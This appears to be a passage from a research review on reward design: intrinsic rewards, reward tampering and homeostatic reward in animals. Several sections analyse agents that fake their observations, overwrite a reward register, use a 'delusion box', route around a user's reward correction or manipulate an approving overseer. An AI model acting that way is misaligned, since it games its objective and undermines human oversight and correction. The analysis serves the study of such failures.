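These results confirm that indicator features are completely general only over the inputs they cover. Four weights on the right inputs did better than a complete table on the wrong ones. The larger table of up to 480 weights, which also covers the three marks for ruled-out corridor ends, could make the bird search properly, because the bird could then follow the policy "go right unless this end is marked" on the middle square. Sorg and colleagues did not test such a table, but their other results suggest that PGRD would learn it more slowly than the four weights, because it would have to adjust many weights separately for each combination of marks.

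### From small grids to larger problems

A grid with 27 states is useful for this research because the researchers know, or can closely approximate, the best possible performance, so they can measure how much a reward narrows the gap between the agent's performance and that optimum. They can also change one limitation at a time and test thousands of rewards. One clear example is enough to refute the view that an agent always does best with the designer's own reward.

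Such a grid is much weaker evidence of how large or common the gains are elsewhere. Sorg and colleagues built the foraging worlds to expose particular weaknesses and chose features they expected to help with them. In a large system, designers may not know where the model is wrong or which summary of the past would help. They would also need to measure the objective reward over long periods to find good weights, which is much easier in a simulated grid than on a physical robot.

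Acrobot, the two-link robot arm, is a partial check because other researchers designed the task. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that learns without a model, dividing each dimension of the arm's state into 2 to 12 intervals. The objective reward was −1 per step until the tip reached its target height. A reward of about −0.1 plus the current height of the tip did better at every resolution except the coarsest, and switching to it often helped more than changing the resolution. In a second Acrobot experiment, with a perfect model, PGRD did better with six steps of look-ahead than with none. Both experiments used rewards that depend on the arm's state and not on the agent's memory, so the results support giving the agent a separate reward but not rewarding recency or novelty in particular.

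Sorg's thesis also extends PGRD to Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions. Programs for such games usually look ahead a limited number of moves and add an estimate L of how good the final position is. Potential-based shaping has the same effect. If the reward for moving from s to s′ includes an extra γL(s′) − L(s), the intermediate terms cancel, and a plan of H steps receives

objective total + γᴴL(final state) − L(starting state).

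Two plans with the same start and end therefore get the same correction, whereas a general reward can also distinguish between their routes. Sorg reports that tuned rewards outperformed estimates of final positions in several environments, including Othello. These results are stronger evidence than the grid simulations that the method works on a large scale, although they concern planning errors, not rewards for the agent's history.

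### Rewards learned over a lifetime

Many agents learn a policy directly instead of planning with a model. A designer of rewards for these agents needs to know how changing the reward would change what they learn. Zheng and colleagues developed a method for this in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) and applied it to whole lifetimes in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019).

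In the lifetime version, the algorithm draws a task and gives the agent a random initial policy. The agent acts for a while and updates its policy using only the intrinsic reward, whose parameters are η. If an update changes the policy parameters from θ to θ′ = θ + αg(η), the effect of the reward on the later objective return J is

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) · α · (dg/dη).

The first factor measures how the updated policy affects the objective return, and the last measures how the reward changes the update. The algorithm chains several updates together. Following their effects to the end of every life is impractical, so it also learns a lifetime value function, which estimates the objective reward still to come. It then improves η and continues, drawing new tasks and new initial policies as lives end.

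Like the evolutionary simulations, this method selects a reward for its results over many lives, but it follows a gradient instead of trying out a list. It calculates how the reward affects learning, whereas PGRD calculates how the reward affects planning. Because it measures return over the whole life, it can select a reward that makes the agent explore early on, even if the agent collects less in its first attempts.

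Rewards can also depend on what the agent has come to expect. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to improvements in their lives and compare themselves with others, even though both can make them unhappy. They simulated agents whose reward depends on the payoff from the task and also on prior expectations and relative comparisons. A simple reward of this kind would be

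r + w₁(r − E) + w₂(r − A),

where r is the payoff, E is what the agent expected and A is a standard of comparison. If both weights are 1 and A is also 1, a payoff of 1 is worth 2 to an agent that expected nothing, but only 1 to an agent that expected it.

Dubey and colleagues found that agents with rewards of this type were less happy but learned faster. This fits the optimal reward problem, in which it doesn't matter how much reward the agent receives as long as it behaves well. These rewards differ from the recency bonus because they depend on expectations the agent has learned about the world. An agent with false expectations therefore receives a different reward for the same payoff than an agent with accurate ones.

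Some recent work has made the two-level search more efficient. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) studies how much data an algorithm needs to improve a reward's parameters while another algorithm fits a policy to that reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies methods of this kind to fine-tuning language models. It also notes that the outer problem may need a rule for choosing between policies that are equally good under the inner reward. For example, every policy maximises a reward of zero, so that reward has no definite objective return without such a rule. Both papers concern optimisation and do not identify which internal features are worth rewarding.

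*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places PGRD and Zheng and colleagues' method in the same family of two-level approaches. It also records which methods have a proof that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged. A method by Lidayan and colleagues has an exact result for agents that learn across many tasks and an approximate one for ordinary reinforcement learning. Another method, which tunes the weights of shaping terms to increase the true reward, has no such proof.

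Such a guarantee is valuable if the agent can find the best policy, but it can be a disadvantage otherwise. When the worm is hidden, the bird with the objective reward goes back to an empty corridor end because that is the best policy under its false model. A potential-based bonus would leave the bird there, since it preserves the best policy under any model, even a false one. The recency reward helps because it changes which policy is best under the bird's model.

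## What an agent values when reward reads its observations or its own state

The share of reward functions that favour staying on depends on their domain, but knowing that share isn't enough to predict what an agent with a particular reward will try to bring about. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a boundary between agent and environment and distinguishes environment states, observations, internal states and actions. It then classifies agents by which of these their utility function depends on. The table gives the paper's example of each type and adds what a hungry agent of that type would want.

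| Utility depends on | Example | What a hungry agent would want |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | A paperclip maximiser, which wants there to be paperclips | Food in its stomach |
| Observations | A virtual reality bot, which wants to build itself a perfect virtual world | A gauge that shows "full" |
| Internal states | A meditation bot, which cares only about inner peace | A memory that reads "full" |
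| Actions | A twitch bot, which just wants to twitch | The movements of eating |

Normally all four hungry agents eat, because eating fills the stomach, moves the gauge and updates the memory. They behave differently when they can get one of these results without the others. An agent can also combine types. For example, someone who wants others to be happy but refuses to lie to them values both environment states and actions. Weakness of will also combines types, because the person pursues outcomes in some mental states and follows habits in others.

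Sorg and colleagues' reward R(i, o, a) can express the last three types and any mixture of them, but not the first. This limitation does no harm in the bird's grid because the bird cannot fake a worm.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents that can change their own inputs. In their model, the environment's output passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a program d for the box to run. If the environment outputs oₑ, the agent observes d(oₑ). At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports the highest reward.

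Their agents are idealised planners, which weigh up all the computable environments that fit their history and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 otherwise. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

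P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work switches to the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box works. If it expects 0.9 per step, it has to be 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become as sure as it needs to by exploring.

They make similar arguments for an agent whose goal is defined by its observations and loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box, and the box can produce the right observations in three, the agent will choose the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation also uses the box, to replace the world's output with something predictable.

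The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which seeks observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will prefer to look at the world, because it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this argument to cases where the agent cannot predict the environment and the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. If the box contained a true random generator, the agent could keep getting surprising observations forever by watching noise.

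A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box may still care about the parts of the world that keep its own program running. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with one that never earns any reward. The original program can always get a reward of 1 from the box, so the agent receives full reward exactly when its program is intact. It then behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still observe threats to its program while using the box, because the box can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

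These calculations depend on the bound on rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace its reward signal with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶. An agent that gave the tile a one-in-a-trillion chance of working would still expect a reward of about 10,000 per step from it. With rewards between 0 and 1, Ring and Orseau's argument about their reward-seeking agent applies only if the corresponding probability is at least one half.

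Better judgement about observations does not remove the problem. Suppose a household robot's reward is a wise and well-informed person's rating of each image from its camera. A clean kitchen and a good photograph of a clean kitchen can produce the same image, so they must get the same rating. If putting up the photograph is easier than cleaning, a planner will do that instead. A black image might mean a power cut or a hand over the lens, and no rating of the image alone is right for both. Whether a reward on single observations leads to good behaviour therefore depends on what else in the environment could produce the same observations, and the designer would have to anticipate all of it.

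### Tampering with a reward's inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information it receives. An agent tampers with the function if it edits the program that computes its reward. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The car's reward program is unchanged and correctly computes the reward for a false location.

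An agent can influence its input without tampering with it, for example by turning its head and changing what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as pushing the relationship between the input and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended.

In one example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. It sees only four squares, and its reward depends on the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. One square in the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by collecting fakes for all four visible squares and then going to look at the goal area.

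Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams of what can causally affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases its reward. In the example, a path leads from the agent's action through the state of the lens and the observation to the reward, so tampering may be an instrumental goal. If there were no such path, the diagram would rule that goal out. The path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

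If the agent relies on the same camera as its reward function, it may also have a reason not to tamper with that camera, because fake images would hide things the agent needs to see. Giving the reward function a separate sensor removes this deterrent, because the agent can then falsify the reward function's input and keep its own view clear. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the distortion as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward before distortion, r is the reward the agent observes, and d depends on the environment state. If the agent has rigged its sensor to always report 1, d is constant and r no longer carries information about ř.

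### Rewards on histories and models

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward that avoids input tampering. Their proof uses the construction that makes any policy optimal, in which the designer rewards the agent only while it has followed that policy. In the grid, the policy is to step up once, step right once and then stay put. The history includes the agent's actions, so the reward can depend on whether the agent went to the square that adds fakes. Everitt and colleagues concede that this reward is useless in practice, because a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. A useful reward would have to recognise from the history that the task is done, however the agent did it.

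Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to define utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history h. It then computes the expected utility over the sequences of hidden states z that the model allows:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z).

Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and this belief satisfies him. A film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

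The environment in his first example has three bits, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this value is flipped. The agent observes s and v but not r. It gets 1 for each correct guess of the current r, and it can use a delusion box to set its observations to anything.

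If the agent leaves the box alone, it always knows r, because r is the s it saw one step earlier. If it uses the box, it has to predict s from its model, and the random changes accumulate. The chance that none has occurred after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in the long run its guesses are no better than coin tosses, with an expected value of 0.5 each. Faking an observation of s doesn't help, since the agent's model includes the box. Hibbard proves that this agent won't use the box.

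The example depends on an unpredictable environment. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations and so has no reason to keep its sensors clear. He also demonstrates his solution only by example, without proving a theorem about a broad class of agents.

Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In the example, Hibbard identifies r as "the variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find a part of its model that fits that description. For a utility function about a person's health, the agent would have to find parts of its model that represent that person and health. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching, and if the wrong part fits, it pursues the wrong goal even though its sensors work perfectly.

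Everitt and colleagues analyse a related proposal in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. In the grid, an agent that remembers going to the fake-diamond square can believe that the diamond in its view is a picture, and the reward can depend on that belief. But the reward function has to interpret the belief correctly. Suppose the predictive model stores "90% likely to be real" as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stays the same, the agent's goal is reversed, although nothing in the world has changed.

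Whether an agent tries to influence its own predictive model depends on how it plans. A planner that foresees how a new model would change its later actions may try to keep the old one. A planner that assumes it will keep using its current model has no reason to influence future ones, if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function distinguishes belief states in which the task is done from those in which it is not. The observations must therefore sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises.

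An agent that picks the action that will get the most human approval may try to win over its overseer, for instance by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* suggests an agent that instead implements the decision rule the overseer would approve of most. Such an agent would avoid an openly manipulative rule because it would get little approval. However, the overseer may still approve of a rule that only appears safe.

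### Rewards that the agent never perceives

People often care about things they will never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. The essay is about when an agent can learn to pursue such a goal.

An agent can't learn to increase a reward that depends on something that makes no observable difference. Suppose one of two actions is always right, but the agent gets the same observations whichever it takes. No amount of experience can teach it which to choose. Giving the agent the expected reward, based on what it has seen, preserves the expected value of every policy, but the agent still can't learn what would raise the true reward.

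The essay therefore defines states by what the agent could observe. An "instrumental state" specifies the probability of each observation after every possible course of action. Two states count as different only if some course of action could reveal the difference, at least statistically. The reward must be a continuous function of this state, and the reward for a probabilistic mixture of two states must equal the average of their rewards, weighted by the same probabilities. The essay proves that for every such reward, some experiment ends with probability 1 and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward for its starting state.

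The essay imagines an agent that wants paperclips and uses levers to operate machinery in a closed box of scrap metal. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore look occasionally to learn how the levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. An agent rewarded for seeing paperclips would open the shutter just to see them.

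This definition protects against fakes that an experiment could expose, but not against a perfect and permanent one. If the agent alters its sensors so that every possible experiment will give the same results as it would in a world full of paperclips, the altered situation and the real one are the same instrumental state and must get the same reward. A reward that also depends on the history could distinguish them, because the history records how the agent altered the sensors. But the essay points out that for any policy, some reward of this kind makes it optimal, as in Shah's construction.

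If the agent receives only a blank observation after it is destroyed, all situations in which it no longer exists are a single instrumental state with a single reward. A robot bodyguard therefore can't prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't.

### A register that the agent can overwrite

The same reward on internal state can lead different planners to behave quite differently. Suppose a register in the agent's memory holds either "empty" or "full", and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step when the register holds "full". The agent can eat, which sets the register to "full" with probability 0.5 and otherwise to "empty", or it can overwrite the register, which always sets it to "full". The discount factor is 0.9 and the register starts at "empty".

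A planner that models the register predicts how each action will change it. Always overwriting is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and always eating is worth half as much, so this planner overwrites the register at every step and never eats.

Some planners, including those of Sorg and colleagues, hold their internal state fixed while planning. If the register now reads "empty", such a planner computes every future reward with the register at "empty", so both acts score 0. If it reads "full", both score 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because the two acts always tie, the planner chooses at random. It eats half of the time, and the register reads "full" on three-quarters of the steps.

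If the act of eating also earns a reward of 0.1, the planner that holds the register fixed always gives eating the higher score. For the planner that models the register, eating adds 0.1 now but loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the next step, so it still overwrites. The two agents have the same reward function and environment but prefer different actions, so what an agent values depends on its planner as well as its reward.

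Holding the register fixed also keeps PGRD, Sorg and colleagues' method for adjusting the weights, from learning how to change the weight on the register's feature. The feature's expected total is the same after either act, so the objective reward provides no information about that weight.

Sorg and colleagues also hold the reward weights fixed during planning, although PGRD changes them at every step. Everitt and colleagues analyse this way of planning as a remedy for tampering with the reward function. In one version of their grid, the agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks, but a user corrects the reward to diamonds if the agent passes by. A planner that foresees the correction but judges the future by its present reward goes around the user and collects rocks. A planner that ignores future changes to its reward takes the direct route past the user and ends up collecting diamonds,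 as intended. This planner has no reason to prevent the correction or cause it.

This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the environment state and not on the stored reward function. A reward on memory could violate the second assumption, for instance by giving the agent a bonus for large numbers in the register that holds its weights. The planner then has a reason to change those numbers only if it models that register.

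A planner that ignores changes in memory also misses legitimate ways to earn reward. A coffee robot that plans as if its request bit will stay at 0 has no reason to go where people make requests. Ideally, a designer would model changes in the registers that record the task and hold fixed the ones that the agent shouldn't try to influence, but a single register can belong to both groups.

### Paying an agent for what it knows

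Rewards on beliefs are useful when the designer wants the agent to find something out. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues consider the task of locating a hidden object. An agent can locate the object without ever seeing it, by checking every place but one. No reward on the environment state and the action can express this goal, because the object is in the same place whether or not the agent knows where it is.

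They let the reward be a function of the belief state b. One choice is

ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s),

where N is the number of possible states. This is 0 when all states are equally likely and log₂ N when the agent is certain. With four rooms, it starts at 0 bits, rises to 0.42 when the agent has found one room empty, to 1 after two empty rooms, and to 2 after three.

Unlike the entropy-based reward, an ordinary reward doesn't increase on average just because the agent learns something. Its expected value under beliefs b is Σ b(s) r(s, a), which is linear in b. Suppose a worm is equally likely to be in the top or the bottom corridor, and the reward is 1 whenever it is in the top one. The expected reward is 0.5. If the bird looks, it will be certain of the top corridor half the time and of the bottom one the other half, so the expected reward still averages 0.5. The entropy-based reward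 rises from 0 to 1 bit in both cases. An observation leaves a correctly updated belief unchanged on average, so only a reward that curves upwards towards certainty increases on average from the observation itself. Under an ordinary reward, looking has value only if it leads to better actions later.

Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the belief-based reward is convex, the value of acting optimally is also a convex function of the belief. Existing planning methods, which represent this value as the highest of a set of flat surfaces, therefore need only small changes. Entropy is curved, but a set of tangent planes can approximate it. Araya-López and colleagues bound the error of this approximation, even though the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

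Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it. Someone who sends a robot to survey an unknown area may not know yet what they will do with the results. The argument is a reply to the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-specified problem should reward the end. A diagnosis task, for example, can finish with a guess that earns a reward if it is right.

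An agent with a correct model can't raise this reward by faking observations, because they don't make a properly updated belief more certain. But it can make the world easier to know. For example, an agent that can move the object might push it into a corner and leave it there. An agent with a wrong model may be certain of something false and still collect the full reward. If the agent can write its beliefs directly, as with the register, and its planner models this, it can collect the reward without observing anything.

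A designer can also reward the increase in knowledge instead of its level. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that the entropy reward is itself a kind of information gain, measured from a belief in which all states are equally likely. It suggests that this reward may distract an agent from its task less than a reward for each new gain would. If the hidden state never changes, the expected gains can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty, but if the state keeps changing at random, the agent can collect gains forever by watching it.

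The weight of such a bonus is usually a matter of trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, derive one from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of statistical inference. In their main setting, the agent pays to make observations of a fixed hidden state and then commits to a final choice. They prove that minimising the theory's objective is the same as maximising

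task reward − cost of observations + 1 × expected information gain,

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). On an eight-by-eight grid task, their agent succeeded in 66.5% of runs, against 2.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but valued only the task reward.

Cooper and Velasquez compared weights in five environments. A weight of 1 gave the most reward in two of them and 0.5 in the other three. They report that the agent gathered too much information in the environment where right and wrong choices were worth equal and opposite amounts.

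A fixed weight on information can't be right in general. Suppose two states are equally likely, a correct choice earns a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.1, and one look reduces the reward by 0.1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Looking raises the expected value of the choice from 0 to 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 penalty, so an agent rewarded only for the task wouldn't look. But looking also provides 0.37 nats of information, and 0.08 − 0.1 + 0.37 is positive, so the agent looks. If the designer measures reward in units one-twentieth the size, the rewards and the penalty are all multiplied by 20. The sum becomes 1.6 − 2 + 0.37 = −0.03, and the agent doesn't look. The theory fixes the weight on information, but choosing the units of reward has the same effect as choosing that weight.

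### Agents that learned from a reward

Most of the agents discussed here explicitly calculate how much reward or utility their actions will bring. An agent trained with a reward need not do so. In policy-gradient training, a common method for neural networks, the agent tries an action and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

r · ∇ log π(a | situation),

which makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward r is positive. The reward determines how strongly each experience changes the agent. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to represent the reward or to want it.

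In the register example, suppose a policy-gradient agent overwrites the register with probability p and eats otherwise, so its average reward is p + 0.5(1 − p). If one adjustable parameter sets the log-odds of overwriting, the expected push towards overwriting is 0.5 · p(1 − p). This is 0.125 at p = 0.5, about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001, and zero at p = 0. An agent that never tries overwriting is never trained to do it, however much reward it would bring. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which no one would allow a real robot to do.

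Training selects for agents that get reward, but it doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward in training. If the register read "full" exactly when the agent had eaten, an agent that cares about food and one that cares about the register would score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, but few people want as many descendants as possible. An agent that already cares about food may have a reason to avoid overwriting the register, if it foresees that the resulting rewards would train it to stop eating.

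That last argument works only if the agent comes to care about food before it gets a chance to tamper, and understands how training would change it. It is also less reassuring for language models, because they learn from text, some of it about rewards and training, before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore reason about reward from the start, and training could strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a high score. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

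The objection shows that an agent trained on a reward won't necessarily want to tamper just because tampering maximises that reward. It doesn't affect the results about planners that do maximise expected reward, which include Hibbard's agents and, within their limits, the birds of Sorg and colleagues. Tampering can also still do harm during training. If the household robot happens to hold a photograph in front of its camera and gets a high rating, the update makes it more likely to do so again, whatever it was trying to achieve. A rating that depends only on the image can't train the robot to prefer a clean kitchen to a perfect photograph of one.

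## Evidence from animals whose rewards depend on bodily state

Food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one, so at least some of an animal's rewards seem to depend on its bodily state. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to do whatever reduces a bodily need, a theory known as drive reduction. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) turned this idea into a reward function for reinforcement learning.

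### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory describes the body, H, by variables such as glucose level and temperature. Each variable hᵢ has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal value. Drive is the distance of the body from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The exponents n and m are adjustable, and setting both to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome changes the body by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

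r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. Suppose a bird that is 6 units of energy below its set point eats a meal worth 6 units. Its drive falls from 36 to 0, so the reward is 36. If it then eats an identical meal, its drive rises from 0 to 36 and the reward is −36.

These exponents also make the hungry bird avoid risk. A guaranteed three units of food gives a reward of 27, while an even chance of six units or nothing gives 18 on average. Another need can also reduce the reward for food. If the bird is also 6 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 51, before the first meal and 36 after it, so the meal's reward is only 15. Keramati and Gutkin relate this to findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

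### Why the proof needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of drives, so it keeps the body as close to its set points as circumstances allow. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps. For any path that ends at the set point, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

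The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the discounted drives in the last bracket. If γ is 1, that bracket is multiplied by zero and every path has the same total. The hungry bird could follow any of these:

| What the bird does | Drive after each step | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 0, 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Waits a step, then eats | 36, 0 | 36 | 32.4 |
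| Starves until it is 10 units short, then eats 10 units | 100, 0 | 36 | 26 |

Without discounting, the bird loses nothing by starving first, because it earns back the whole punishment when it eats.

Potential-based shaping explains the same result. The reward D(H) − D(H′) equals a shaping term, D(H) − γD(H′), minus a penalty of (1 − γ)D(H′). The shaping term doesn't affect which policy is best, so only the penalty matters, and it is zero when γ is 1. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy, but this follows only if reward is the change in drive. An animal that received a penalty equal to its drive at every step would have a reason to stay near its set points even without discounting.

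In the 2014 model, the body changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that has reached its set point never needs to eat again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) models a body that uses up its resources over time, and shows that the equivalence still holds.

### Alcohol, water and salt

Keramati and Gutkin simulated older experiments and checked whether their model reproduced the pattern of results, but they did not fit it statistically to the animal data. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory cannot easily explain this,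 because warming a body that is already at its set point increases drive. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learn to warm up in advance because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later.

Another experiment separated drinking from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it more slowly as their thirst passed. The second group showed no interest in the yellow key, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

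To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin replace K in the reward with K̂, the animal's estimate of K from taste and smell. Reward then depends on both the body and an observation, which can be misleading. They suggest that animals like saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate K. Saccharin is the counterpart of the fake diamonds in Everitt and colleagues' grid.

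*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fits the model to data. Rats that are short of sodium prefer sodium chloride to potassium chloride, but they like lithium chloride as much as sodium chloride, apparently because the two taste the same to them. Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters until potassium chloride made up about 10% of what the simulated rats drank, as it had with real rats. Matching one number with six parameters is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the same simulated rats reproduced changes in dopamine that were not part of the fit. Many neuroscientists think bursts of this brain chemical signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

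### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

The clearest evidence that animals can recompute a value from their bodily state comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They implanted tubes in the mouths of 12 rats to deliver liquids. Before each squirt of a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, a metal lever emerged from the wall and a sound specific to that lever played. Another lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

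Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without delivering any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

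Later that day, Robinson and Berridge delivered the salt again after each time its lever appeared. The rats now responded to the taste with the tongue movements they normally make for pleasant foods, but the lever was no more attractive to them than before they tasted the salt. After five days of free access to salt, the lever lost much of its appeal, even though the rats had liked the strong solution the last time they tasted it.

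Standard models of learning do not predict this. In a simple version, the rat stores one value V for the lever and updates it after each squirt by

V ← V + α(r − V).

With α at 0.1 and a reward of −1 per squirt, V is about −0.995 after 50 pairings and has not changed when the salt-depleted rat sees the lever. Even if the salt is now worth +1, the rat has to taste it seven times before V becomes positive. Storing a separate value for each combination of lever and bodily state does not help either. The value for "salt lever while depleted" would still be at its starting point, and if that is zero, the rat should ignore the lever.

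The result makes sense if the rat remembers that the lever predicts saltiness and evaluates saltiness for its present bodily state. In the homeostatic theory, the rat would compute r(H, K̂) with the new H. If K̂ is 6 units of sodium and the drive is again the squared deviation, the value is −36 for a rat at its set point and +36 for a rat that is 6 units short. The rats could not have learned from experience that salt is good when sodium is low, so they were probably born with a tendency to value it in that state.

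But a homeostatic reward function is not sufficient by itself. An agent trained on this reward that stored only the lever's average value would still avoid the lever. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that would approach the lever at once, because it learns to predict the sensory properties of each outcome and computes the reward from the prediction.

### Other explanations

Robinson and Berridge explain their result by incentive salience, the power of a cue to attract an animal and make it want what the cue predicts. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) adjusts the learned value of a cue by a factor κ, which represents the present state of the brain and body. Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds log κ to the learned value, so a value of −1 becomes positive once κ exceeds about 2.7. Multiplying by a positive κ could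 not change the sign. The factor has to be specific to salt, because the sugar lever became no more attractive. Keramati and Gutkin object that incentive salience cannot explain why the rats warmed up before receiving alcohol, since their bodies were still in a normal state when the cue appeared and κ would not have triggered a response.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals store a separate value Vᵢ for each type of reward and weight it by a present need mᵢ:

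V = Σ mᵢVᵢ.

If the salt lever has a stored value of 1 for salt, its total value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the weight on salt does, without any prediction of individual outcomes. The experiment therefore rules out a single stored value per cue, but not stored values in general.

Animals don't always revalue outcomes so quickly. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which salt-depleted rats did not repeat actions that had earlier produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats succeeded because a distinctive cue was present and could itself become attractive. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) also describes evidence that animals often have to learn in which bodily states an outcome is desirable. Instant revaluation may therefore be limited to certain cues and to needs for which evolution has prepared the animal,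 such as the need for salt.

### Tests with dopamine recordings

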